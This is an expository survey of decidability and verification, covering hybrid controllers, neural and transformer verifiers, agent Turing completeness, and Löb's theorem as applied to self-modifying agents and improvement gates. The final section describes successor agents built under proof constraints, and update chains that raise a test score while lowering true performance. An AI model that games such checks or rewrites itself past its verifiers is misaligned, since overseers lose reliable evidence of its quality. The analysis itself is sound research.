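The margin makes more sense for a car. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 75 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 75.05 metres away, an algorithm with a margin of 0.1 metres may report a possible collision, although the car would stop 5 centimetres short. Few engineers would mind that false alarm. But the margin applies to every condition, including those on speed, and an extra 0.1 metres per second at the start adds half a metre to the stopping distance.

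The margin also covers only errors in the calculation, not changes in how well the car brakes. On a wet road where the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 112.5 metres to stop, so a "no collision" answer for dry roads does not rule out a collision there. The model has to include the range of possible braking strengths from the start.

Time and the number of switches between modes must also be bounded. Raising these limits repeatedly may eventually expose a collision, but it can never prove that none will happen. A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant, as it does for a loop in a program. For the car on a dry road, a suitable invariant is v² ≤ 12d, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. While the car brakes, v² and 12d both fall at the rate 12v, so the invariant stays true. If the controller makes a decision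 every 0.1 seconds, it may let the car continue at constant speed only when v² ≤ 12(d − 0.1v), and must otherwise brake. At 30 metres per second, this means braking unless the obstacle is at least 78 metres away. Since v² is never negative, the invariant implies that d is never negative, however long the car drives.

### Planning with unreliable observations

This controller has exact values for its distance and speed, but a robot with poor sensors may have only probabilities for its position. Researchers model its situation with finitely many states, actions whose effects are partly random, and observations that only partly reveal the state. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability over unlimited time. This is true even when the robot receives no observations,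 so its plan is a list of actions.

There are only finitely many states, but their probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the probabilities can serve as counters. Suppose a plan has m left turns followed by n right turns, and random events in the environment act as fair coin tosses. If there are two tosses for each left turn, the probability that all come up heads is 4^(−m). The probability is 4^(−n) with two tosses for each right turn, and 2^(−(m+n)) with one toss for every turn of either kind. These three probabilities are equal if m = n. Otherwise, the average of the first two is at least 25% larger than the third. The environment only has to store whether each series of tosses has included a tail yet, and over enough repetitions one can tell from the frequencies whether m = n. One can therefore construct a problem in which a plan is likely to succeed only if it repeatedly lists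 every step in the run of a two-counter machine that halts.

No algorithm can distinguish planning problems where some plan almost certainly succeeds from those where every plan almost certainly fails, so even a wide margin between the two cases doesn't help.

Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable because there are then only finitely many plans, though there can still be a great many. A plan must specify an action for every series of observations, so with two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ plans, or about 10³⁰⁸. According to the lecture slides *POMDP*, the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Good sensors help even more than a step limit. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that linear programming can find many types of plan in polynomial time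 if the robot always knows its state and the problem lists all the states explicitly.

### Neural networks in the loop

Many newer controllers are neural networks, which engineers train rather than program by hand. At each step, the network receives the state of the plant (the physical system under control) and returns a command. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a control loop ever reaches a bad state, even if the plant only stores the network's output and returns it as the next input.

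Their network carries out one step of a two-counter machine each time it runs. Its units compute weighted sums and replace negative results by 0, an operation written here as r(y) = max(y, 0). Let p be the number of the current instruction. For instruction number k, the quantity

a = r(p − k + 1) − 2r(p − k) + r(p − k − 1)

is 1 if p = k and 0 for every other whole number p. The three kinds of instruction for a counter c then become:

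- "add 1": c changes to c + a, and p to p + a
- "subtract 1 unless c is 0": c changes to r(c − a), and p to p + a
- "go to instruction j if c is 0": p changes to p + a + (j − k − 1)·r(a − c)

When p isn't k, a is 0 and nothing changes, so one network can contain all the instructions side by side. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers (the layers between input and output).

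Stability, meaning that the system settles back to its resting state from any starting point, is also undecidable. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves this for linear plants controlled by networks of the same kind.

All these results concern unlimited time. For a fixed number of steps and a linear plant, the problem is decidable for the same networks. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes it as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For non-linear plants, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) states that exact safety is undecidable even over a limited time. Most tools therefore work like interval analysis and calculate a region certain to contain every state the system can reach. If the region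 overlaps the bad states, the result is inconclusive.

These regions tend to grow with every step. Suppose a tool uses upright squares, and the plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright square that contains the rotated square is √2 times as wide, so after 20 steps the square is 1,024 times as wide as at the start, although the true set of states has not grown. Practical tools use better shapes, but *Vancomycert* (2026) gives the accumulation of such errors as the reason this approach cannot provide guarantees for unlimited time.

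Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, with networks of at most a thousand neurons. Some of the results were:

| Task | Time covered | Control steps | Tools that proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | 50 | all four |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 5 s | 50 | two |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 40 s | 40 | none |
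| Balance a pole on a cart | 10 s | 500 | one, for a smaller set of starting states |

For the quadrotor, one tool needed 33 seconds, while another, which divided the starting states into 1,024 parts, needed almost an hour. Overall, the tools could prove almost exactly what they could a year earlier. For a single pendulum, three tools proved the controller correct, while the fourth, immrax, found a violation. The results differed because immrax models the network as adjusting its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds.

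*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presented CLIPPER, which encloses the plant and the network between linear bounds and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. On last year's version of the benchmarks, with time divided into discrete steps, it proved six of the eight specifications that hold, over 20 to 50 steps, but failed on the quadrotor and the spacecraft. Such a proof does not cover what the plant does between steps.

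An invariant can remove the limit on time for neural controllers as well. For the braking car, it is enough to prove that whenever v² ≤ 12d and the network's output is to drive on, v² ≤ 12(d − 0.1v). This proof only has to consider a single run of the network, but it shows the car is safe for a drive of any length.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, to prove a safety rule for a car in a single lane with another car ahead or behind. The proof allows reaction times and braking strength to vary within limits. If a network sometimes breaks the rule, a monitor can check each command as the car drives and replace a forbidden one with a safe alternative. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer checked two networks trained in the simulator that came with the task and found numerous situations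 in which the networks chose unsafe actions. The simulator did not match the task's written description of how the cars move, and the problem persisted after they tried to correct the mismatch.

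## Verifying neural networks, from recurrent nets to transformers (1991 to 2026)

Verifying that a neural controller obeys a braking rule means checking whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output, such as "drive on" when the car is too close to an obstacle. Whether an algorithm can always do this depends on how the network is built and how precisely it calculates.

For many networks it is hard to specify the right output. Bollig remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that anyone who could write down formally which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to recognise dogs. But we can specify that tiny changes to a picture must never change the answer, or that a loan decision must not depend on the applicant's gender. To check a network against such a specification, we look for inputs that violate it.

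### One choice for each unit

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers. Each unit adds up fixed multiples of the previous layer's values and a constant. A ReLU unit (short for "rectified linear unit") then applies r(y) = max(y, 0), as in the controller that imitated a two-counter machine. One of Bollig's examples has three ReLU units and computes the larger of x and y:

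r(x − y) + r(y) − r(−y).

Suppose we want to know whether the output can reach 2 when x and y are at most 1. Call a unit "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we choose which units are on, only linear expressions remain. If the first two are on and the third is off, the output is x, so reaching 2 would require x > y > 0, x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, which is impossible. None of the other seven combinations has a solution either, so the output never reaches 2.

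The same method works for every ReLU network, so the question is decidable. Linear programming can check each combination of active and inactive units in polynomial time, but n units have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. If a suitable input exists, a list of the units that are on is enough to confirm this quickly. The problem is hard because ReLU units can evaluate logical formulas. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

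1 − r(s − p − q)

is 1 if "p or q or not s" is true, and 0 if it is false. A network can add up one such expression for each clause of a formula. To exclude inputs such as ½, it can also output r(p − ½) + r(½ − p) − ½ for each variable p, which is 0 only when p is 0 or 1. The formula can be made true exactly when some input makes all these extra outputs 0 and the sum equal to the number of clauses. Deciding whether a formula can be made true is the best-known NP-complete problem.

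Verification remains decidable when specifications use "for all" and "there exists" and refer to several networks at once, because linear statements about real numbers are decidable. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a small ReLU network always picks the same class as a large one.

Some networks use smooth functions instead, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which don't split into finitely many linear pieces. Bollig presents a proof that if a network may use sigmoids, hyperbolic tangents, ReLU and a logarithmic version of ReLU, deciding statements about such networks is equivalent to deciding statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials. Exponentials and logarithms can express multiplication, since xy = e^(ln x + ln y) for positive x and y. Bollig lists as an open problem whether an algorithm can decide all these statements.

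### Networks with a memory

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates the state with each new item. Longer sequences require more on-or-off choices, so one can't try all the combinations.

In 1991 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine. The two-counter controller is a similar network whose stored numbers can grow without limit. But a network can also store any amount of information in the digits of a fraction between 0 and 1. Bollig uses this to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent network accepts at least one sequence.

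The proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Given some pairs of strings, is there a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, whose first strings join to form the same text as their second strings? For the pairs A = (1, 110) and B = (101, 1), the sequence AB is a solution, because the first strings, 1 and 101, join to form 1101, and so do the second strings, 110 and 1.

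A recurrent network can check a proposed sequence with two numbers, t for the first strings and u for the second, both starting at 0. To append a digit to a string, it halves the number and adds ½ if the digit is 1. The binary digits of t then spell the string backwards. Item A changes t to ½ + t/2, and item B changes it to 5/8 + t/8. One formula covers both cases:

new t = r(½ + t/2 − (1 − A)) + r(5/8 + t/8 − (1 − B)).

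Here A is 1 if the current item is A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B. Since t stays below 1, subtracting 1 makes the sum for the rule that doesn't apply negative, and r turns it into 0. Similarly, A changes u to 3/8 + u/8 and B changes it to ½ + u/2. After A and then B, both t and u are 11/16.

The network accepts a sequence if t = u at the end. A simple recoding makes every string in the puzzle begin with 1, which ensures that different strings give different fractions. The network therefore accepts some sequence exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Bollig's own version reaches the same result using automata that make random choices.

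The fractions gain digits with every item, so the proof fails if precision is fixed. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, note that a network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. In principle, one can search all of them, but a thousand 16-bit numbers already allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states.

### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, usually with a code for its position. For each position, an attention layer scores the positions in the text and averages their numbers, giving more weight to positions with higher scores. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

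We can use a transformer as a classifier that accepts a text if a certain number at the last position is positive. The simplest question about it is whether it accepts at least one text. For a spam filter, a practical variant is whether a message can contain every word on a list of warning signs and still get through.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied this question for encoders, which process a complete text without generating a new one. They found that the answer depends on the precision of the numbers and the length of the text:

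| Precision | Length of text | Is there an accepted text? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | unlimited | undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | unlimited | undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits | unlimited | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Any of these | at most n tokens | decidable, but NP-complete or harder |

The proofs for the undecidable cases use attention that goes only to the highest-scoring positions, and give each position i a code that includes both i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. They start from an undecidable problem about tiles whose edges must match. A text can list the tiles of a triangle row by row, with each row one tile longer than the last. The rows begin at positions 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on, which are the sums in the position codes, so the codes help locate the tiles that must match. Logarithmic precision is enough because each position number in a text of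 a million tokens needs at most 20 bits.

The problem in the last row is NP-complete if the limit n is written as n strokes, but NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary, because a short binary number can allow very long texts. NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" can be confirmed in exponential time given the right hint. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem. This is a theorem, while the same claim about NP-complete problems is only a conjecture.

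### A polynomial in two attention layers

Special position codes are unnecessary. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer and colleagues used no position codes and gave every token the same attention weight. This is a special case of softmax, the formula practical transformers use to compute attention weights. Such a transformer can test polynomial conditions on how often each token occurs.

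For example, let x be the number of a's in a text and y the number of b's. The following transformer accepts a text exactly when x² − 2y² = 1. The text aaabb has x = 3 and y = 2, and an end marker makes it six positions long.

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions. It gives 3/6 = 1/2 for a, 2/6 = 1/3 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.
2. Each position that holds an a keeps the number 1/2, and every other position replaces it with 0. A ReLU unit does this with r(1/2 − (1 − A)), the same switch as in the recurrent network. Other units do the same for b and the end marker.
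3. The second attention layer averages again. Three of the six positions hold 1/2, so the average is 1/4, which is (x/6)². The other two averages are 1/9 = (y/6)² and 1/36.
4. Let d = x² − 2y². The last feed-forward network calculates d/36 = 1/4 − 2/9 = 1/36 and (2 − d)/36 = 2/36 − 1/36 = 1/36. It outputs the smaller of the two, using min(u, v) = u − r(u − v).

The output is positive only if d is greater than 0 and less than 2, so d must be 1, since it is a whole number. The end marker is needed for the constant 2 because every term must be divided by the same 36. The transformer also accepts the text "a" and any text with 17 a's and 12 b's, in any order.

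A polynomial with more unknowns needs more letters, and each additional degree needs another attention layer, unless new letters are added whose counts stand for products, in which case two layers are enough. For any polynomial equation, one can therefore build a transformer with two attention layers that accepts at least one text exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. By the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any text. A transformer with a single averaging layer can test only linear conditions on the counts, and the same question is decidable.

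Nobody knows whether one of these transformers, which has three attention layers and an alphabet of six letters, accepts any text. Its letters form three pairs. For each pair, there is a difference between the number of times its two letters appear in the text, and the transformer accepts the text if the cubes of the three differences add up to 114.

A transformer of this kind cannot test whether the number of a's is even. On texts that contain only a's, it can only combine polynomial conditions on the text's length, and a polynomial changes sign finitely many times. So beyond some length, the transformer must accept all these texts or reject them all.

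Transformers can learn to approximate such tests. Sälzer and colleagues trained transformers to recognise texts in which the number of b's is at most the kth power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The training texts had up to 500 letters. Accuracy was about 99% on new texts of the same lengths and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. This is good evidence that trained transformers can go beyond linear counting, but not that they carry out the exact test. The undecidability proof needs the exact test, because a transformer built from an equation without solutions must reject every text.

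### Fixed precision

The example accepts aaabb by a margin of 1/36. For a text of n letters, the margin is 1/(n + 1)², which takes about 40 bits to represent when n is a million. With a fixed number of bits, the margin rounds to 0 when the text is long enough, and the transformer then rejects texts it should accept. A fixed number of bits also allows only finitely many position codes, so the codes have to repeat. Limits like these make the question decidable in the third row of the table.

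Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that the question, though decidable, is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique-hard attention, so some cases need memory exponential in the transformer's size. In unique-hard attention, each position attends only to the position with the highest score, with ties going to the leftmost or the rightmost. The result also holds with fixed precision. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

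The proof makes a small transformer count very far. Consider texts such as

0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1111b#

where the binary number before each letter must go up by 1. At each #, attention goes to the nearest earlier #, and the feed-forward part checks that the number there is exactly 1 smaller. With N digits instead of four, the transformer grows only polynomially with N, but the shortest text it accepts has 2^N blocks.

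Bergsträßer and colleagues then joined many such texts into a table with 2^N columns. The transformer compares a letter with the one above it by attending to the most recent position with the same binary number. Each row can therefore represent a Turing machine's tape with 2^N squares, and each row must follow from the one before. If the machine uses its tape to count through all the numbers with 2^N binary digits, the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^N) tokens. For N = 10 that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens, so a tester who tried texts in order of length would never reach it in practice.

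This result is consistent with an upper bound by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, who showed that the question is in NEXPTIME for some fixed-precision encoders. The counting construction relies throughout on a rule that the encoders in that bound lack, which restricts attention to earlier positions and picks the nearest one when scores tie.

### Text generation and agents

A language model generates text one token at a time, running again on the longer text after each token. Each run uses a fixed number of layers, but the number of runs is unlimited, so the process can work like a loop in a program. The generated text can also store intermediate results, and researchers call such text a chain of thought.

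Several papers have proved that transformers are Turing complete in this setting, meaning they can simulate every Turing machine. Qiao, Yu and colleagues point out in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) that most of these proofs use a different transformer for each limit on input length, and ask whether one fixed transformer can handle inputs of every length.

They proved that it cannot with fixed precision, even with a chain of thought. Simple arithmetic provides a counterexample. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different values, but in a long enough sum the position codes repeat and very small attention weights round to 0, so the transformer can't tell every sum from every longer one.

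Qiao and colleagues showed that, even with unlimited precision, changing any one token except the last in an n-token text changes the output scores of an L-layer transformer by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This bound shrinks towards 0 as the text grows. Changing one digit of a sum changes the correct answer, so on long enough inputs the transformer can't always score the right answer above the alternatives by a fixed margin. They leave open whether a single transformer of unlimited precision is Turing complete when no such margin is required.

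They define an agent as transformers run in a loop with an external memory and simple tools for reading and writing it. For every Turing machine, they construct an agent with fixed-precision transformers that gives the same results. In each round, the transformers look up which of the machine's rules applies, and the tools update the memory. So no algorithm can decide, for every such agent and task, whether the agent ever finishes.

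This theorem assumes unlimited memory, since the space the agent may need grows with the number of steps. It also depends very little on transformers in particular. They only have to reproduce a finite table of rules, and the agent would be just as Turing complete with a lookup table in their place.

Qiao and colleagues also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. With 30 operations, an agent that did one operation per round was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering in one go. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better, or did worse, because one faulty step could make the result wrong. These findings concern reliability and don't test Turing completeness, which involves inputs of unlimited length.

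### Deployed models

The last row of the table fits deployed language models best. They store each number in a fixed number of bits and have a context window, which limits how many tokens they can process at once. For a text of limited length, a transformer carries out a fixed series of calculations, much like a large feed-forward network. An algorithm can therefore decide whether some text that fits in the window produces a given output.

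The answer for texts of unlimited length can even be wrong for such a model. If 42 replaces 114 in the transformer for sums of cubes, the idealised version accepts some text, because a solution exists. But the known solution corresponds to a text of about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ letters, and earlier searches ruled out any solution whose text would fit into a realistic context window. A deployed version that calculated exactly would therefore reject every text it could process.

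Decidability helps little in practice here, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a checker that runs the model without examining its weights must try every allowed text in the worst case. Examining the weights can help a lot in particular cases, but the problem is still NP-complete or harder in general.

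An agent that can save files is closer to an ordinary computer. Its memory is finite, but large and expandable. Treating that memory as unlimited is therefore as reasonable an idealisation as it is for ordinary programs.

Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that, with fixed precision, floating-point addition can give different results depending on the order of the terms. Adding many tiny numbers one by one to a very large one may change nothing, while adding the tiny ones together first may change the total. Their results therefore assume a fixed order of calculation. A proof about a deployed model must either make the same assumption or allow for every order the hardware might use.

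### What current tools can verify

Katz and colleagues tested their method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. They could settle many questions by trying far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off units. Interval analysis can often show that a unit is always on, or always off, for the inputs being checked. Tools now usually apply it, or a more precise method of the same kind, to the whole network first, then split the problem into cases only for the units still undecided.

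This works best when the inputs vary little. The 2023 round of the annual competition for these tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allowed only a few pixels to change. The networks in the 2026 competition for control loops, which have to work over many steps and a range of starting states, had at most a thousand neurons. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a tool can verify without knowing how large a set of inputs the proof covers.

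Verification of transformers is further behind. The 2023 competition included some small image-classification transformers, with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe substantial progress on verifying feed-forward networks but call transformers "largely out of reach". Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that the existing methods for verifying transformers were all incomplete, meaning they could fail to prove properties that hold.

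Another approach is to verify a simpler program instead of the transformer. C-RASP is a small language whose programs count how many tokens so far meet a condition and compare the counts. A program that checks for balanced brackets, for instance, counts opening and closing brackets and accepts a text if the totals are equal at the end and the closing count was never ahead. But no algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it is trivial (a program that rejects every text, for example).

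*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents a tool that can prove that two C-RASP programs accept the same texts, or that one accepts only texts the other accepts. The tool translates the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has good verification tools. For each of the paper's benchmarks, finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. The proofs don't apply to trained transformers, because the existing translations into C-RASP start from idealised transformers of a particular kind.

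## Whether a system can vouch for its own checker or its successor (2003 to 2026)

A proof about a controller or a neural network is only as reliable as the program that checks it. If that program accepts proofs in a system F, fully proving it correct requires showing that F never proves anything false, and therefore that F is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent and contains enough arithmetic. The same difficulty arises when a machine has to prove that its replacement is trustworthy.

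### Löb's theorem

One might ask F for less, namely to vouch for its proofs of one particular sentence S. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this hardly helps. If F proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then F already proves S. ("Provable" here means provable in F.)

The derivation assumes that F proves "if S is provable, then S". It uses a sentence L, produced by Gödel's diagonal method, that means "if L is provable, then S".

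1. Suppose L is provable. Then F also proves "L is provable", because it can check the proof by calculation. Together with L, this gives S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
2. By the assumption, if S is provable, then S. So if L is provable, then S.
3. That is exactly what L means. F can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so F proves L.
4. F therefore also proves "L is provable", and from this and L it proves S.

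If S is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes the second incompleteness theorem, because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "F is consistent". The theorem also applies to sentences that might well be true. For example, a proof in F of the seemingly trivial statement "if F proves that no three integer cubes add up to 114, then none do" would yield a proof that none do, which would settle an open problem.

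### Machines that rewrite themselves

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. Its initial program contains an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as expected future reward. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current program, which would continue to search for better rewrites. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best available choice, relative to the axioms, rather than a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

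The machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time or memory. This did not worry Schmidhuber, who argued that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt improvements that they have tested and not proved.

Löb's theorem makes some ordinary improvements hard to prove. If a rewrite installs a new proof searcher, that searcher will make further rewrites. The machine may then need to prove that these will be good, when it can establish in advance only that the new searcher will have proved them good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe this problem for agents that build successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, so that the pattern repeats.

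Suppose an agent may print a whole number only after proving in F that the number is not a sum of three integer cubes. Before building a faster successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule, the agent must prove that the successor will never print a sum of three cubes. It can easily prove that the successor prints k only if F proves that k is not such a sum. It still needs to show, for every k, that if F proves k is not such a sum, then k is not one.

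F cannot prove that step even for k = 3. Since 3 = 1³ + 1³ + 1³, F proves that 3 is a sum of three cubes. If F could also prove "if F proves that 3 is not a sum of three cubes, then 3 is not a sum of three cubes", it could conclude that F does not prove this falsehood. An inconsistent system proves everything, so F would have proved its own consistency. For k = 4, F can prove the step, but only because it can already prove that 4 is not a sum of three cubes, and an agent that has to settle each case beforehand gains little from a successor.

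An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let F₀ be the usual axioms of arithmetic, let F₁ add the axiom "F₀ is consistent", let F₂ add "F₁ is consistent", and so on. An agent with F₁ can approve a successor with F₀. If the successor printed a sum of three cubes, F₀ would have proved that the number was not such a sum, and could also prove by calculation that it was. F₀ would then be inconsistent, which F₁ rules out. But the successor cannot approve another agent with F₀. A chain that starts from F₁₀₀ ends after a hundred successors. More ingenious choices of axioms give endless chains, but a successor still cannot prove its own system consistent, as its builder could.

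### Ways round the obstacle

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude only that A is provable, so it is not permitted to act on A. It can ask for the proof and check every line, as the recipient does in proof-carrying code. This requires no trust in the assistant, but the machine must repeat the checking for every decision. Checking is also impossible if the machine has only a short proof that some astronomically long proof of A exists.

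A more convenient rule would let the machine act on A once it has proved either A or "A is provable". Weaver found that this leaves gaps. The machine might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either part. It might also prove that A(n) is provable for every n, but be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)". This happens if A(n) is "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in F". For each n, either A(n) is true and a calculation proves it, or n encodes such a proof, in which case F is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). F can therefore prove that A(n) is provable for every n, but "for every n, A(n)" means that F is consistent, which F can't prove.

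Weaver's solution adds a new term, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. One may infer from A that A is assertible, but the new axioms do not allow the reverse inference. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and even that the statement of its own consistency is assertible. An agent that may act on assertible sentences avoids both gaps.

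Adding the reverse step would make the system inconsistent, as the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows. If the sentence were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts it, so it is false. With the reverse step, its falsehood would imply that it is not assertible, which is what it states, so it would also be true. Without that step, the agent can act on A but may never conclude that A is true. The system must also omit the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. Weaver proved that this system never makes a false arithmetical sentence assertible if the original system is sound, but the designers have to supply that assumption of soundness.

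One can also change the logic. The derivation of Löb's theorem uses three properties of "provable":

- if F proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable
- if A and "if A, then B" are provable, so is B
- F can prove that every provable sentence is provably provable

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same three properties and become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves. It offers two replacements. Any such logic has to weaken self-reference, the agent's confidence in itself, or one of the three properties.

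Limiting the length of proofs helps less than one might expect. For a fixed limit, such as a million characters, F can prove "if S has a proof within the limit, then S" by checking every text up to that length, but this is far too slow to be practical. A single argument covering all limits would be better, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such arguments. Suppose F proves, for all k at once, that a statement p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, F then proves p(k) itself for every k beyond some point.

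The obstacle seems to weaken if agents work with probabilities instead of proofs. If an agent is 90% sure of A and 90% sure of "if A, then B", it may be only 80% sure of B, so the second property fails when "provable" becomes "at least 90% certain". Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketch some positive results. They consider an agent that chooses its complete policy, its action for every possible observation, in one calculation. If only outward behaviour affects the payoff, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could already have chosen the modified behaviour.

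But an agent that chooses everything at once has no later decision to trust. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, Demski and colleagues have to assume that its separate choices never combine badly. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) finds it plausible that an estimator that revises its estimates as new arguments come in could trust itself without running into the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. This is a conjecture, and even if it holds, the estimator's trust could be misplaced.

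### Systems that rely on tests

Löb's theorem does not apply to a system that accepts an update because it passes some tests, since the system never tries to prove its own soundness. Current self-improving language-model agents mostly work this way. One part proposes a new prompt or code change, and an automated check accepts or rejects it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period.

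Tests are limited by undecidability instead. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no gate that always stops can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. If the current program scores 0, one can write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate is wrong either way, like the virus detector in Cohen's argument. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. They also proved that no such gate can do the seemingly easier job of returning one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list.

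Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If it always stops and is wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program can do the same job by working through every possible series of tosses and taking the majority verdict.

It is easy to build a gate that may reject some improvements. For example, it could accept only candidates that output 1 within a million steps. This gate rejects the self-referring candidate, because running the gate alone takes that candidate more than a million steps, but the only loss is that one improvement.

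In practice, scores cover only a limited number of tests and steps. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then try every proposal in a finite list and find one that improves the limited score, if there is one, but it can't establish that the true score improves. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. Similarly, a program could memorise the answer to one more test question with each update while losing the ability to answer two questions outside the test.

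Statistical gates also have to remain reliable over a long series of updates. A gate that lets through 1% of harmful changes will accept about ten of every thousand harmful changes, and the total grows without limit as updates continue. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires the error rates to add up to a finite total while the gate continues to accept useful changes. It proves that some kinds of gate cannot meet both conditions and gives constructions that can. These results apply to yes-or-no decisions about changes to a system's parameters.

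### Verifying a proof checker

Verifying a proof checker for a system F means showing that its code accepts only proofs that follow F's rules, and that those rules never lead to a falsehood. The first claim is an ordinary statement about a program, and Löb's theorem does not stop F from proving it, but proving the second requires something stronger than F.

In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant with a core of about 400 lines, to verify a detailed model of that core. Without further assumptions, he could prove the rules consistent only if he left out the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the full rules consistent, he added an axiom that provides a still larger set. The MetaRocq project, which verified a checker for much of Rocq (the new name of Coq) in Rocq itself, instead assumed that every calculation in the theory ends. That assumption implies consistency, so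 Rocq cannot prove the assumption.

A consistency proof for Lean has existed on paper since 2019, according to Broekhoff's lecture slides (2025). The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and assumes that certain very large sets exist. The POPL conference abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) reports that nobody had yet produced a machine-checked proof of soundness by January 2026.

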